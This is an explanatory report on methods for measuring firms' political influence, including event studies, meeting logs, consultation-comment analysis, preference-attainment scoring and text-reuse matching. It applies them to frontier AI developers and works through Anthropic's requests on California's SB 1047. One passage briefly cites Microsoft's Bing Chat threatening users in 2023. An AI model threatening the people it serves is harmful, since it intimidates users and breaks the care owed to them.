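Suppose a share has an α of zero and a β of 1.5. If the market rises by 2%, the share's expected return is 3%. If the share rises by 5% instead, its abnormal return is 2%. A further abnormal return of 1% the next day would make the cumulative abnormal return 3%. A short window may miss a slow reaction, while a long one includes price changes caused by unrelated news.

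In *Estimating the Value of Political Connections*, Fisman studied Indonesia under President Suharto. A consulting firm in Jakarta had rated the 25 largest business groups from 1 to 5 for their dependence on political connections, which gave Fisman scores for 79 listed companies. He found six episodes between 1995 and 1997 when rumours about Suharto's health reached the stock market. He compared returns across the ratings instead of calculating abnormal returns for each share. In all six episodes, companies with higher ratings did worse on average.

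The gap was wider when the rumour was more serious, as measured by the fall in the Jakarta index after allowing for movements in other Asian markets. For each extra 1% the index fell, a company's shares lost another 0.28 percentage points for each step up the scale. Fisman asked investment bankers how far the index would have dropped if Suharto had died suddenly, and the most common answer was 20%. His equation gives a loss of about 5.8 points per step for a drop of that size, or 23 points between the bottom and the top of the scale. He warns that this estimate goes far beyond the data, because none of the real episodes was nearly that severe.

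Acemoglu and colleagues found a similar effect in the United States, where institutions are stronger. On the afternoon of 21 November 2008, during the financial crisis, news leaked that Geithner would be nominated as Treasury Secretary. He had never worked in the private sector, so the researchers identified his ties from his official calendar, from boards he shared with executives and, more crudely, from whether a firm had its headquarters in New York City. Of 603 financial firms, 63 had at least one tie, but only nine had all three. Using only one measure would have left many of the other 54 classed as unconnected.

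Connected firms gained about 6% relative to other financial firms after the first full day of trading, and about 12% after ten trading days. The government rescued Citigroup during the same weekend, but the effect remained when Acemoglu and colleagues dropped the 10% of firms whose shares moved most closely with Citigroup's. Connected firms' shares fell in January 2009, when tax problems threatened Geithner's confirmation, which makes it less likely that the earlier gains were a coincidence.

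Acemoglu and colleagues found no gain for connected firms when presidents nominated Paul O'Neill, John Snow or Jack Lew as Treasury Secretary, and Goldman Sachs's shares fell relative to the market when its chief executive, Henry Paulson, was nominated. They conclude that connections matter most in a crisis, when a Treasury Secretary has unusual discretion and turns to people he knows for advice and staff. One of them, James Kwak, wrote about cultural capture in Carpenter and Moss's volume, but they consider it an unlikely explanation here because a general sympathy for banks would not favour connected firms over unconnected ones of similar size.

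Meetings produced a much smaller effect. In *All the President's Friends*, Brown and Huang used White House visitor logs to identify 2,401 meetings between federal officials and executives of large and mid-sized listed US companies from 2009 to 2015. From one day before a meeting to ten days after it, the company's shares had a cumulative abnormal return of about 0.38%. After Trump's election in 2016, shares of companies whose executives had visited the Obama White House did about 0.7% worse over three days than shares of similar companies without such visits. After their meetings, the visiting executives' companies also won more government contracts and received more favourable regulatory actions than comparable firms.

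All these results measure investors' expectations, which may be wrong. An executive may also visit the White House because a contract is already close, so the timing of visits isn't random. The election is a better test because the companies did not choose its timing, although a change of president also changes many policies at once.

### Why the method transfers poorly to AI

Until recently several frontier developers had no public share price. SpaceX, which had bought xAI, went public in June 2026. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI was still private on 1 December and expected to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). In September Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public",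 according to Garfinkle's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026).

A new listing doesn't solve the problem immediately. Acemoglu and colleagues estimated normal returns from 250 trading days ending 30 days before the event. By that standard, the first event anyone could study for Anthropic would fall around January 2028. A shorter estimation period is possible, but the first months of trading may be atypical. Most existing holders must wait up to 180 days to sell all their shares, and the founders and larger holders up to 365, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Large sales at the end of those periods could move the price without any political news.

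Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta have long price histories, but they earn most of their money from advertising. If a safety rule cut the value of a company's AI models by 10%, and those models made up 5% of the company's value, the share price should fall by 0.5%, which is less than many shares move on an ordinary day.

The developers also own parts of each other. The Tech Portal reports that Amazon and Google each held a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, and that Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia bought more shares in a private placement alongside the offering. If an official's decision helped Anthropic at the expense of Google's own models, Alphabet's share price might hardly change.

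Political news often affects all the developers at once, and they are now large enough to move the market. The Nasdaq Composite index rose as much as 1.9% at the open on the day of Anthropic's debut, which NBC attributed to relief in AI stocks. Subtracting the market's return on such a day removes part of the effect the researcher wants to measure. Comparing developers with each other instead would miss any benefit they share. According to the Revolving Door Project, Musk, Sacks and Mark Zuckerberg reportedly persuaded Trump in May 2026 to drop an executive order that would have regulated frontier models, and a softer version followed. If that account is right, developers that took no part in the lobbying benefited too.

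Another obstacle is that the effect is small relative to ordinary movements in share prices. If a share's abnormal return typically varies by 2% a day, it varies by about 2% × √12, or 6.9%, over a 12-day window. A study would then need about 2,600 independent meetings to have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.38% at the usual 5% significance level. If five developers each visited the White House once a month, they would take more than 40 years to reach that number.

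### Whether officials simply need the firms' knowledge

Beneke Avila concedes that officials may meet often with developers because they need information that only the developers have. Meeting counts would then be high even if officials ignored everything the developers asked for.

The objection is a good one, but governments partly choose how much their officials depend on the companies. The US government's AI testing centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and had no permanent leader in November 2026, according to the Associated Press. Officials with more staff who understood the models would need fewer meetings with the companies to learn the basics. Fiebelkorn cites an argument that South Korea's government worked closely with business in the 1960s without the usual stagnation, partly because new public boards ended a monopoly over information.

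Expertise also doesn't easily explain why some firms get access more often than others. Brown and Huang found that companies that gave more to Obama's campaigns were more likely to have access to his White House. Donations are a poor measure of expertise, although firms that expected to do business with the government may have had reasons both to donate and to visit.

Comparing developers' meetings with officials before and after a draft rule is published is more useful than a total for both periods. Suppose developers attend 16 of the 20 meetings an agency holds about a rule before publishing the draft, and 12 of the 30 it holds afterward. Their overall share is 56%, but it was 80% while officials were deciding what to write and 40% after the draft was public. Shares are better than counts for this comparison because the two periods may differ in length.

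A high share of early meetings doesn't refute the objection by itself, since officials need facts most when they start drafting. The researcher should also check whether university laboratories, independent auditors and non-profit groups that test the same models asked for early meetings and didn't get them. Registers don't list refusals, but freedom-of-information requests may uncover them.

Researchers can also look at who attended and what they discussed. Officials who want technical knowledge would likely meet mostly engineers and safety researchers and discuss matters such as how to run a test. Developers have no special expertise in how large a fine should be or whether a national law should override state laws. If they dominate early meetings on those subjects as well, officials' lack of technical knowledge is a poor explanation for their access.

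Another approach is to compare developers with similar expertise but different political relations. Anthropic and OpenAI both build frontier models, but the US government banned the use of Anthropic's tools in February 2026 after a dispute over ethical limits, and OpenAI then reached an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified systems. If officials working on safety rules wanted only technical knowledge, they should have continued to consult both companies about equally. A sudden drop in technical meetings with one of them, on a rule that applied to both, would suggest that officials were choosing whom to meet partly for political reasons. However, two companies are too few for a statistical test, and Anthropic might have asked for fewer meetings.

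## Analysing consultation comments and the evidence firms supply

A written comment on a government consultation provides more detail than a meeting register, which may reduce an hour's conversation to one line. The comment gives the firm's own words in full, including what it asked for and what evidence it offered, with a date, a name and the number of the rule or request it answers. Like a register entry, it is evidence of access rather than influence, because officials may ignore it.

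In the United States, most such comments come from notice and comment rulemaking. An agency publishes a proposed rule, accepts written comments from anyone, and must consider them before it issues the final rule. The agency must repeat this process to change the rule later, and anyone who thinks it broke the procedure can go to court, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026). The Supreme Court has also held that agencies have a procedural duty to respond to significant comments, and *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* traces how that duty developed.

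Most federal agencies use regulations.gov to post their proposals and the comments they receive, with a separate file, called a docket, for each proceeding. They also open dockets for requests for information, in which they ask questions before proposing any rule. Anthropic's March 2025 submission on the national AI plan was a response to such a request.

Although anyone may comment, commenters are not a representative sample of the public. Rossi and Stack (2023) write that regulated firms and other business interests often dominate the comments on the substance of a proposal. In many proceedings, no individual citizen or public interest group comments.

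### From docket to dataset

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) studies comments on AI submitted to US federal agencies and illustrates most of the steps in such an analysis.

1. **Collect the dockets.** Tran and colleagues searched the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, for eight terms such as "frontier model" and got 208 results. They kept 40 dockets, from ten agencies, that strongly concerned AI and had led to a government response such as a report or guidance. They filed freedom-of-information requests for 146 comments that agencies had not published.
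2. **Remove duplicates and comments with little content.** Of 13,698 comments, 10,452 were shorter than two pages. The researchers dropped these, along with any comment whose text was more than 90% identical to another in the same docket. In one such pair, an animation artist and a small-business owner had sent almost the same letter about AI and copyright. After some further exclusions, 2,664 comments remained.
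3. **Classify the commenters.** This includes merging names, so that Google LLC, Google Inc. and DeepMind count as one organisation.
4. **Extract the requests and the citations.** For each request, an analyst records the provision, the change the commenter wants and the reason given. For each citation, the analyst records the source and who produced it. Tran and colleagues extracted only citations.
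5. **Check the coding by hand.** Two people label a sample without seeing each other's answers or the software's, and then compare.

The usual measure of agreement in the last step is Cohen's kappa, κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the share of items on which two coders agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 90 items out of 100 and would be expected to agree on 50 by chance, κ is 0.40/0.50, or 0.8.

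Small choices in these steps can change the result. Fan and Yao (2026, *Who Gets Heeded?*) studied comments to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and had to infer from each comment's title whether an organisation had sent it, because the bulk data don't show this. One set of rules classed 28.6% of comments as organisational, and a stricter set 14.4%. 56.8% of the comments consisted only of an attached file. Many organisations submit PDFs, so an analyst who reads only the text typed into the web form will miss much of what companies send.

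Analysts should also check duplicate comments before deleting them. If three developers file the same paragraph as their trade association, that is evidence that they acted together, and the analyst should count them as one group. *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns, therefore groups commenters into coalitions before judging whether each one got what it wanted.

### Whether comments change rules

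*A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, analysed over 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It found that business commenters influenced the content of final rules while other commenters did not. Earlier studies had found little sign that commenting gave business disproportionate influence. The 2006 paper also found that business influence grew as business supplied a larger share of the comments, which matters for frontier AI because developers may supply most of the informed comments.

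Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) suggests that counting how often an agency mentions a firm's comment when explaining its final rule is a poor measure of the firm's influence. As Tran and colleagues report, Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record they can defend in court while keeping their freedom to decide. An agency may therefore mention an AI developer many times and still reject most of its arguments.

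The other third of citations came with a change, but agencies revise a lot of text without prompting from commenters. Fan and Yao split EPA rules into individual obligations, such as a deadline or a reporting duty, and followed 12,243 of them from proposal to final rule. The agency revised 69.0% of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed and 51.5% of the rest. Even if comments caused the whole gap of 17.5 percentage points, about three-quarters of the revisions to the heavily discussed obligations would have happened anyway. When they compared obligations within the same rule, the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Most revisions were to obligations that no commenter had mentioned.

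The measured amount of change also depends on how a researcher defines change. Andrew Leahey, writing on the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Notice & Comment* blog, reports that only one-third of proposed obligations survive to the final rule. A "success rate" for a firm's comments means little unless it is compared with how often text changed when the firm did not comment on it.

Some changes to a rule matter much more than others. *When Will They Listen?* found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised about economically important rules. Requests to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time, and substantive requests succeeded significantly less often. In Fan and Yao's data, organisations made up most of the commenters on 87% of the heavily discussed obligations that the EPA only polished, compared with 57% of those it changed in substance. But their software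 judged the size of each change by how similar the two texts were, and a hand check showed that it could not reliably tell polishing from substance. Replacing "may" with "must", for example, alters only one word but can create a legal duty.

Wording copied from a comment into a final rule is a more specific clue to influence. *DOCKET* (2026) paired 1,000 comments with provisions that agencies had modified or added, and a language model judged each pair. In 13.8% of pairs, the final rule used phrasing from the comment that was absent from the proposal, and in 35.4% the agency had rejected the suggestion. The share with copied phrasing was 26.0% for new provisions and 10.8% for modified ones. These rates don't apply to comments in general, because the sample leaves out provisions that stayed the same. Several commenters may also have used the same phrase, so an analyst has to find out who wrote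 it first.

Comments on published proposals also cover only the middle of the process. Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski argue that agencies make many of their most important decisions, and most need outside information, well before they publish a proposal. In *Understanding commenter influence during agency rule development*, Naughton, Schmid and colleagues studied almost 500 comments from that earlier stage on 36 transport rules. They argue that commenters help to set the agenda at that point. Of the older studies, theirs covers the closest parallel to the requests for information on AI.

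Firms can lobby again after the comment period, when the White House budget office reviews the draft rule. In a study of more than 1,500 regulations, *Influence and the Administrative Process*, Haeder and Yackee (2015) found that rules were more likely to change during this review when only business groups lobbied, but did not find the same for public interest groups. An analyst who reads only the docket would see the change but not the lobbying that preceded it.

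### What commenters on AI cited

Tran and colleagues asked what evidence each kind of commenter supplied. They didn't try to measure changes to rules, because many of the dockets they studied had not led to any regulation.

The researchers used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to extract citations, with separate instructions for hyperlinks, footnotes and reference lists. To test the model, they annotated 101 comments by hand. About 80% to 82% of the items the model extracted matched a human annotation. It found about 90% of the sentences containing citations, 82% of the links, and 81% of the footnotes and references, but only 65% of authors' affiliations. The researchers counted near matches as correct, so the rates would be lower under a stricter test.

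Another program assigned organisations to industries and was right in 84 of 100 test cases. The researchers kept only its more confident answers. They sorted most sources by rules, such as treating any address ending in .gov as a government resource, and gave the rest to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Of the 623 Claude classifications they kept and checked by hand, 620 were correct. Google and Anthropic both have an interest in AI rules, so the hand checks could also reveal bias in the companies' favour.

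Of the 26,540 citations in the final dataset, 54% were to websites, 20% to research articles, 19% to government resources and 6% to legal sources. Tran and colleagues used a regression for count data that adjusts for each comment's length, organisation and docket. The last column below is each group's ratio multiplied by their baseline of 4.01 citations for a business comment of typical length.

| Commenter | Citations relative to business | 95% confidence interval | Expected citations at typical length |
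|---|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 | 1.74–3.32 | 9.6 |
| Civil society | 2.32 | 1.83–2.95 | 9.3 |
| Government | 2.15 | 1.29–3.59 | 8.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 1.33–2.08 | 6.7 |
| Business | 1.00 | n/a | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 0.48–0.79 | 2.5 |

Extraction errors probably don't explain the gap. If the software found 90% of universities' citations, it would have to find fewer than 38% of businesses' citations to produce a ratio of 2.4 when both groups actually cited equally often. But the published error rates combine all commenters, so a smaller bias is still possible.

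The gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited at 7.84 times the business rate according to the paper's text and 8.16 times according to its chart. The coefficients in the appendix reproduce 7.84, so the chart probably comes from a different run of the model. The difference is small compared with the chart's confidence interval of 4.56 to 14.60. The number of dockets is also unclear, since the appendix lists 26 instead of 40. Perhaps the filters left 14 dockets without any comments.

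Trade associations cited legal sources at 3.33 times the rate businesses did, and government resources at 2.29 times. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms and their associations divide the work, with the associations making the legal and regulatory case. If so, the figure for businesses alone understates how much evidence the industry supplies, and an analyst should also count evidence from the associations to which developers belong.

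Citing one's own work was common in every group. Of 779 commenters, 55.8% did so at least once. Thirty-eight commenters made 2,093 of the 3,817 self-citations (54.8%), an average of 55 each, compared with about two for everyone else. These 38 were 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations or coalitions. Businesses didn't differ reliably from other groups in how often they cited themselves.

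When businesses cited their own research, 64.1% of the citations were to preprints, papers that had not yet gone through peer review, compared with 48.6% for civil society and 38.5% for universities. Tran and colleagues present this difference only as a direction for further study. The business figure represents 75 of 117 citations. A few companies could have supplied many of those 117, which would make the estimate less certain than its published interval of 55.1% to 72.2%. Preprints are also a normal way to publish in AI. They made up 41.9% of all the research citations, and the groups didn't differ significantly in their use of them after adjustment.

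The article's discussion states that business commenters most often refer to their own research, but the numbers don't support this. Only 15.6% of the research that businesses cited was their own, compared with 40.3% for universities.

The main limitation for studying frontier developers is that "business" covers every kind of company that commented. Businesses sent 709 comments. Suppose 50 came from frontier developers and averaged eight citations each, while the other 659 averaged 3.7. The average for all businesses would still be 4.0, half the developers' figure. Researchers interested in developers should select their comments by name and report each company separately. If five developers had each filed once in all 40 dockets, there would be 200 comments, few enough to code by hand.

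The categories may also fit developers poorly. If a company cites safety tests published on its own site, the citation is classed as a "website", the same as a news story. The study also doesn't examine why commenters cite a source, so a paper that a firm cites to attack counts the same as one it relies on.

### Information capture

Information capture is the legal scholar Wendy Wagner's name for control over a regulator's decisions that a group gains through the volume or complexity of the information it supplies. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, Wagner (2010) blames Congress and the courts for not requiring anyone to filter what enters the process, which gives participants an incentive to supply too much information rather than too little. In a 2011 version of the article, Wagner adds that some legal doctrines meant to open agencies to public view have encouraged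 participants to overwhelm the agencies.

A firm that might sue over a rule has reason to put every possible objection on the record, and the agency has to address the significant ones. Each added technical appendix takes officials more time, and a small charity that can't afford experts may give up following the argument. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research in which organised interests submitted massive comments that seemed aimed at "packing the record" for later litigation.

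Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture, since businesses cited less than most other groups. This is reasonable evidence against the version of the theory in which companies overwhelm officials with references, but it is a weak test of Wagner's version.

Wagner's theory is about volume, but the regression adjusts for length. By its estimates, doubling the length of a comment multiplies the expected number of citations by about 2.4, the same as the gap between universities and businesses. A business comment twice as long as a university's would therefore contain about as many citations and give officials twice as much to read. Tran and colleagues also removed supplementary attachments such as reports, because they wanted only the evidence that commenters cited directly, but those attachments add to the volume that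 worries Wagner. A closer test would compare total pages, including attachments, and count the technical issues each commenter raised.

The other problem, which is more serious for frontier AI, is that officials can usually look up what a comment cites, but a developer's most valuable information may have no public source. If a company writes that its internal tests found a proposed safeguard ineffective, that claim is important to the agency but doesn't raise the company's citation count, so officials may depend most on the comments with the fewest citations.

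Companies can also influence officials by withholding information. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) give the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the technical and institutional choices behind them. Casper and colleagues argue that selective disclosure biases the evidence available to governments. They add that requiring strong evidence before regulating can then favour the companies that hold it. They support stronger disclosure rules, but their point about access to evidence doesn't depend on that position.

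A citation from a university is not necessarily independent of industry either. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023. Casper and colleagues cite research showing that most computer science faculty have at some point worked for large technology companies or taken their money. The self-citation measure records only whether a source came from the commenter's own organisation, so it would miss a professor who cites a Google paper or a company that cites a university study it paid for. Recording who wrote and funded each source would show how much of the cited evidence developers produced or paid for.

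An analyst can measure information capture more closely by coding factual claims instead of citations. Suppose a developer's comment makes 40 claims, of which ten cite outside work, ten cite the company's own papers and 20 rest on unpublished internal data. A university's comment also makes 40 claims, and 36 of them cite outside work. By citation count, the university supplied more evidence, 36 to 20, but the count doesn't show that nobody outside the company can check half of the developer's claims. The analyst can then see which of those 20 claims reappear in the agency's later documents, and whether officials asked for the data or had another body repeat the tests. If the agency adopted a claim unchecked, that is evidence that it depends on the firm, but not yet evidence of capture, because the claim may be true and, as Carpenter warned, a rule that suits a firm may have other causes.

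Requests for information often list specific questions, so an analyst can also check what developers leave out by recording in a grid which questions each one answered. If five developers all answered the questions about economic benefits and skipped the one about failed safety tests, the pattern would be worth investigating, even though five firms are too few for a statistical test. Trade secrets, legal advice or a page limit could also explain a gap, so the next step is to ask the agency whether it requested the missing answers privately and what it received.

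## Comparing what firms asked for with what the rule says

Once a rule is final, an analyst can compare it with what a firm asked for in consultation comments or letters to legislators and see how much the firm got. Political scientists call this preference attainment. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) describes it as one of three broad approaches to measuring influence, all of which have shortcomings. The other two are process tracing and "attributed influence", which relies on people's opinions about who is influential.

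### Turning wishes into a score

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Split the rule into provisions that could change separately, such as a reporting deadline and a maximum fine.
2. Draw a scale for each provision. Some have a natural unit, such as days or dollars. Others need an invented scale, for example from 0 (no duty at all) to 10 (the strictest version anyone proposed).
3. Place the firm's wish on the scale, using only what it said before the text changed.
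4. Place the first text, the final text and any drafts in between. Two people should do this separately and compare their answers.
5. Calculate how much of the gap between the firm and the first text had closed by the end.

If *w* is the firm's wish, *d₀* the first text and *d₁* the final text, the share gained is

G = (|d₀ − w| − |d₁ − w|) / |d₀ − w|

Suppose firm A wants a 2, the first text scores 8 and the final text scores 4. The distance between the text and the firm's position falls from 6 to 2, so G is (6 − 2)/6, which means the firm gained two-thirds of what it sought. The table adds three other firms facing the same rule.

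| Firm | Stated wish | First distance | Final distance | Share gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, which lobbied | 2 | 6 | 2 | 67% |
| B, which never lobbied | 2 | 6 | 2 | 67% |
| C, which asked for 0 but would have settled for 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| D, which wanted a stricter rule | 10 | 2 | 6 | −200% |

Firm B did nothing but has the same score as firm A, because the formula doesn't include what either firm did. A's lobbying may have changed the text, or the legislators may have changed their minds for other reasons and pleased both firms. *Structural lobbying power* (2026) addresses this problem by including organisations that lobbied little or not at all in its analysis, which draws on a survey of interest group leaders in eight European polities during the Covid-19 pandemic. Their attainment can serve as a baseline for the groups that did lobby, but a survey of that kind needs many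 organisations. Few frontier developers stay silent on a major safety bill, so an analyst may have to look instead for individual provisions on which a developer stayed silent.

Firm C got exactly what it would have settled for but scores only 50% because it opened with an extreme demand. A firm that asks for little, or waits to see what is likely to pass and then endorses it, can score 100%. For example, counting OpenAI's remark that it could "live with" California's Senate Bill 53 as a request would give the company a perfect score for accepting a bill that had already passed.

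D's score looks extreme only because the first text was already close to what D wanted. If D had wanted an 8, the first distance would have been zero and the score would be undefined. For firms that defend the existing text, it is better to report the change in points.

The score also depends on the starting point. Analysts often compare the final text with the first draft, but they can also compare it with the reversion point, which is what would happen if no rule passed. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) found that including a reversion point changes assessments of success, although different ways of including it give largely similar results. If having no law counts as 0 in the example, firm A gains nothing, because the outcome is 2 points from its wish with or without the law, even though the rule is a success for A when measured from the first draft. Firm D does succeed when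 measured from no law, because the outcome is 6 points from its wish instead of 10, a gain of 40%.

### Anthropic's requests on California's SB 1047

Senate Bill 1047, by the Californian state senator Scott Wiener, is a good test case because one developer published an itemised list of requests and each version of the bill is public. The 3 July 2024 version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would have required their developers to write a safety and security protocol and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a cyberattack causing $500 million of damage.

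On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that it did not support the bill but would if the legislature made all of Anthropic's proposed changes. The letter lists six main changes and nine minor ones. The table compares them with the version the California Legislature passed at the end of August. A request scores 1 if the final text met it in substance, ½ if it met part of it, and 0 if it met little or none of it.

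| Anthropic's request | Text of 3 July | Text sent to the governor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any harm, enforce only against missing or false safety plans and imminent catastrophic risks | Fines for any violation | Fines only after harm or imminent risk, but injunctions for any violation | ½ |
| Make the quality of the safety plan a factor in judging "reasonable care" | Mentioned only in proposed jury instructions | Listed as a relevant factor | 1 |
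| Abolish the new Frontier Model Division | Division writes guidance and reviews certificates | No division, but an existing agency writes guidance and binding audit rules | ½ |
| Drop uniform pricing | Required | Gone | 1 |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | Required | Required | 0 |
| Protect whistleblowers only over the safety plan | Also covers unreasonable risks where no law was broken | Same | 0 |
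| Expect less precise and reproducible testing plans | Specific tests and replicable methods set out before training | General procedure before training, replicable records before release | ½ |
| Let outsiders test a model before the developer has | Wording unclear | Exemption for reasonable evaluation | 1 |
| Remove perjury and criminal penalties | Certificate under penalty of perjury | Ordinary statement of compliance | 1 |
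| Exclude military operations from "critical harm" and drop its catch-all clause | Catch-all, no exclusion | Catch-all stays, exemption only for conflicts with federal contracts | 0 |
| Publish a redacted plan instead of filing it with the division | Filed with the division | Redacted plan published and sent to the attorney general | 1 |
| Drop whistleblower duties for contractors | Contractors covered | Ban on retaliation stays, most other duties move to the developer | ½ |
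| Treat a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | Computing threshold only | Computing threshold plus $10 million | ½ |
| Replace deletion of a model with secure storage | Courts may order deletion | Neither deletion nor secure storage named | ½ |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 0 |

The scores add up to 8 out of 15, or 53%. They are judgements, and a second coder might give the exemption for federal contracts half a point, which would raise the result to 57%. The result would be 73% if every partial success counted as a full one, and 33% if they all counted as failures. It makes sense to publish the 33%, 53% and 73% figures together, since how partial successes are counted matters more here than most other decisions in the method.

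Anthropic (2024) made a similar estimate, telling Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August that the bill now seemed "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". The company was judging a slightly earlier text, because the legislature amended the bill again the next day, according to the bill-tracking service LegiScan (2024).

The second letter is also evidence of what Anthropic would have accepted. In July, the company promised to support the bill only if it got every change it asked for, and said it "may or may not" support a bill with some of them. Four weeks later, after about half the changes had been granted, it said the bill's benefits "likely" outweighed its costs and the remaining burdens were probably manageable. The July list therefore seems to have gone beyond the company's minimum, although the company may instead have changed its mind. Comparing a firm's statements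 from different dates is one of the few ways to check for exaggerated demands when studying a single firm.

A list of requests can't capture changes that the firm did not anticipate. The July text required annual outside audits from 2028. The final text brought them forward to 2026 and made the rules for auditors binding. Anthropic had not asked for anything on audits in its first letter, and in its second it complained that the new audit rules were ambiguous. Adding the audit changes as a sixteenth row with a score of −1 would lower the total to 7 out of 16, or 44%.

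### Who moved the text

Wiener said that the August amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account (Los Angeles Times, 2024). *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024) includes a longer statement, in which he refers to the concerns of "Anthropic and many others in the industry". This is much better evidence of influence than the 53%, because it comes from the person who changed the text. But a sponsor who wants votes has a reason to advertise his concessions, and Wiener did not credit Anthropic alone.

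Other people also asked for changes. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin says that feedback from startups and larger companies led to the removal of uniform pricing, and that people's worries about excessive overhead led to the removal of the Frontier Model Division. He worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which backed the bill. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) also sent Newsom their "serious concerns" on 15 August, before the bill left committee. Any of these groups could claim credit for some of the same changes as Anthropic.

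Calvin's overview also gives a rough idea of how much the bill changed in ways Anthropic had not requested. Of the 19 amendments it lists, ten correspond to requests in Anthropic's July letter, and an eleventh, which replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", arguably does. The other eight don't correspond to any request in the letter. They include four more seats on the bill's supervisory board and a plan to move a public computing cluster to the University of California. Wiener was evidently revising the bill for several audiences, and had amended it eight times before Anthropic wrote.

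Requests that few others were likely to make are the most informative, because coincidence is a weaker explanation if legislators adopt one soon after a firm makes it. Two of Anthropic's more unusual ideas were a fine-tuning threshold of 10% of a model's original cost and "full securing", under which a developer would keep a minimal number of copies of a dangerous model in secure storage. The final bill contains neither, but it does contain the $10 million figure from the same fine-tuning request, which Calvin describes as a protection for open-source developers. That figure would be a good one to trace first, since earlier letters or drafts might show who proposed it.

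### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, citing concerns about which models it covered, according to Foley & Lardner (2024). Anthropic had not listed coverage among its remaining concerns in its August letter, where it said the bill would affect large developers while largely exempting smaller ones.

The veto changes the scores. Suppose no law is at 0 on a scale, Anthropic's preferred version is at 4 and the July bill is at 8. If the August bill was halfway between Anthropic's version and the July bill, it was at 6, and Anthropic had gained 50%. The veto moved the outcome to 0, which is as far from Anthropic's 4 as the July bill was, so Anthropic's gain falls to zero. A developer that wanted no law would have gained 25% after the August amendments and 100% after the veto. Analysts should therefore score the bill's text and the legal outcome separately.

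After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law and gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Anthropic had asked for 15 days in 2024, when the deadline stayed at three, so it gained none of the 12 extra days that year and all of them in 2025. The working group, the veto and other companies' lobbying could each explain the change just as well as Anthropic's 2024 letter.

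SB 53 was also weaker than Anthropic's proposal in some respects. The July letter had suggested that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its poor safety plan contributed to the harm. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a plan, but caps fines at $1 million per violation. When a rule is laxer than a firm asked for, as here, the distance formula correctly counts the difference as a gap.

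### Matching the words

Analysts use text reuse analysis to find a firm's own wording in a rule. They convert the firm's submission and each draft of the rule to plain text, split them into overlapping sequences of perhaps five words, and look for sequences that appear in the submission and the new draft but not in the old one. Software can do this for thousands of documents, but someone then has to read the matches and check that the plain text is reliable. Bills often mark deletions with strikethrough, and copies that lose this formatting mix the deleted words with the new ones.

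Legal boilerplate causes many false matches. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act of 2025 defines one kind of critical harm partly by reference to conduct that would be a crime if a human committed it. The wording in the New York State Senate's text closely follows California's SB 1047. In one 32-word passage, the only difference is that New York refers to the "penal law" and California to the "Penal Code". The changed word breaks five of the passage's 28 five-word sequences, and the other 23 (82%) match. The definition of "person" in the New York State Senate's 2026 amendment matches SB 1047 for 31 words in a row.

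These matches show that legislators borrow from each other. If a developer had quoted SB 1047 in a letter to New York, software would also have matched the letter to the RAISE Act, even though the developer didn't write the shared wording. Legislators borrow thresholds too. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Act* (2026), a federal bill, defines serious harm using thresholds of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, much like SB 53. To remove such matches, an analyst can discard any sequence that appeared in an older statute or in another legislature's bill.

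Anthropic's July letter and the final version of SB 1047 both contain the words "in determining whether the developer exercised reasonable care", and both name the quality of the safety protocol as a factor in that judgement. Because they match in both wording and substance, this is a better clue to Anthropic's influence than a shared definition. But Calvin notes that reasonable care is the most common standard in tort law, and the July bill had already listed the protocol's "rigor and quality" among the factors for jury instructions. Anthropic may have supplied the sentence, or it may just have anticipated how a lawyer would write it.

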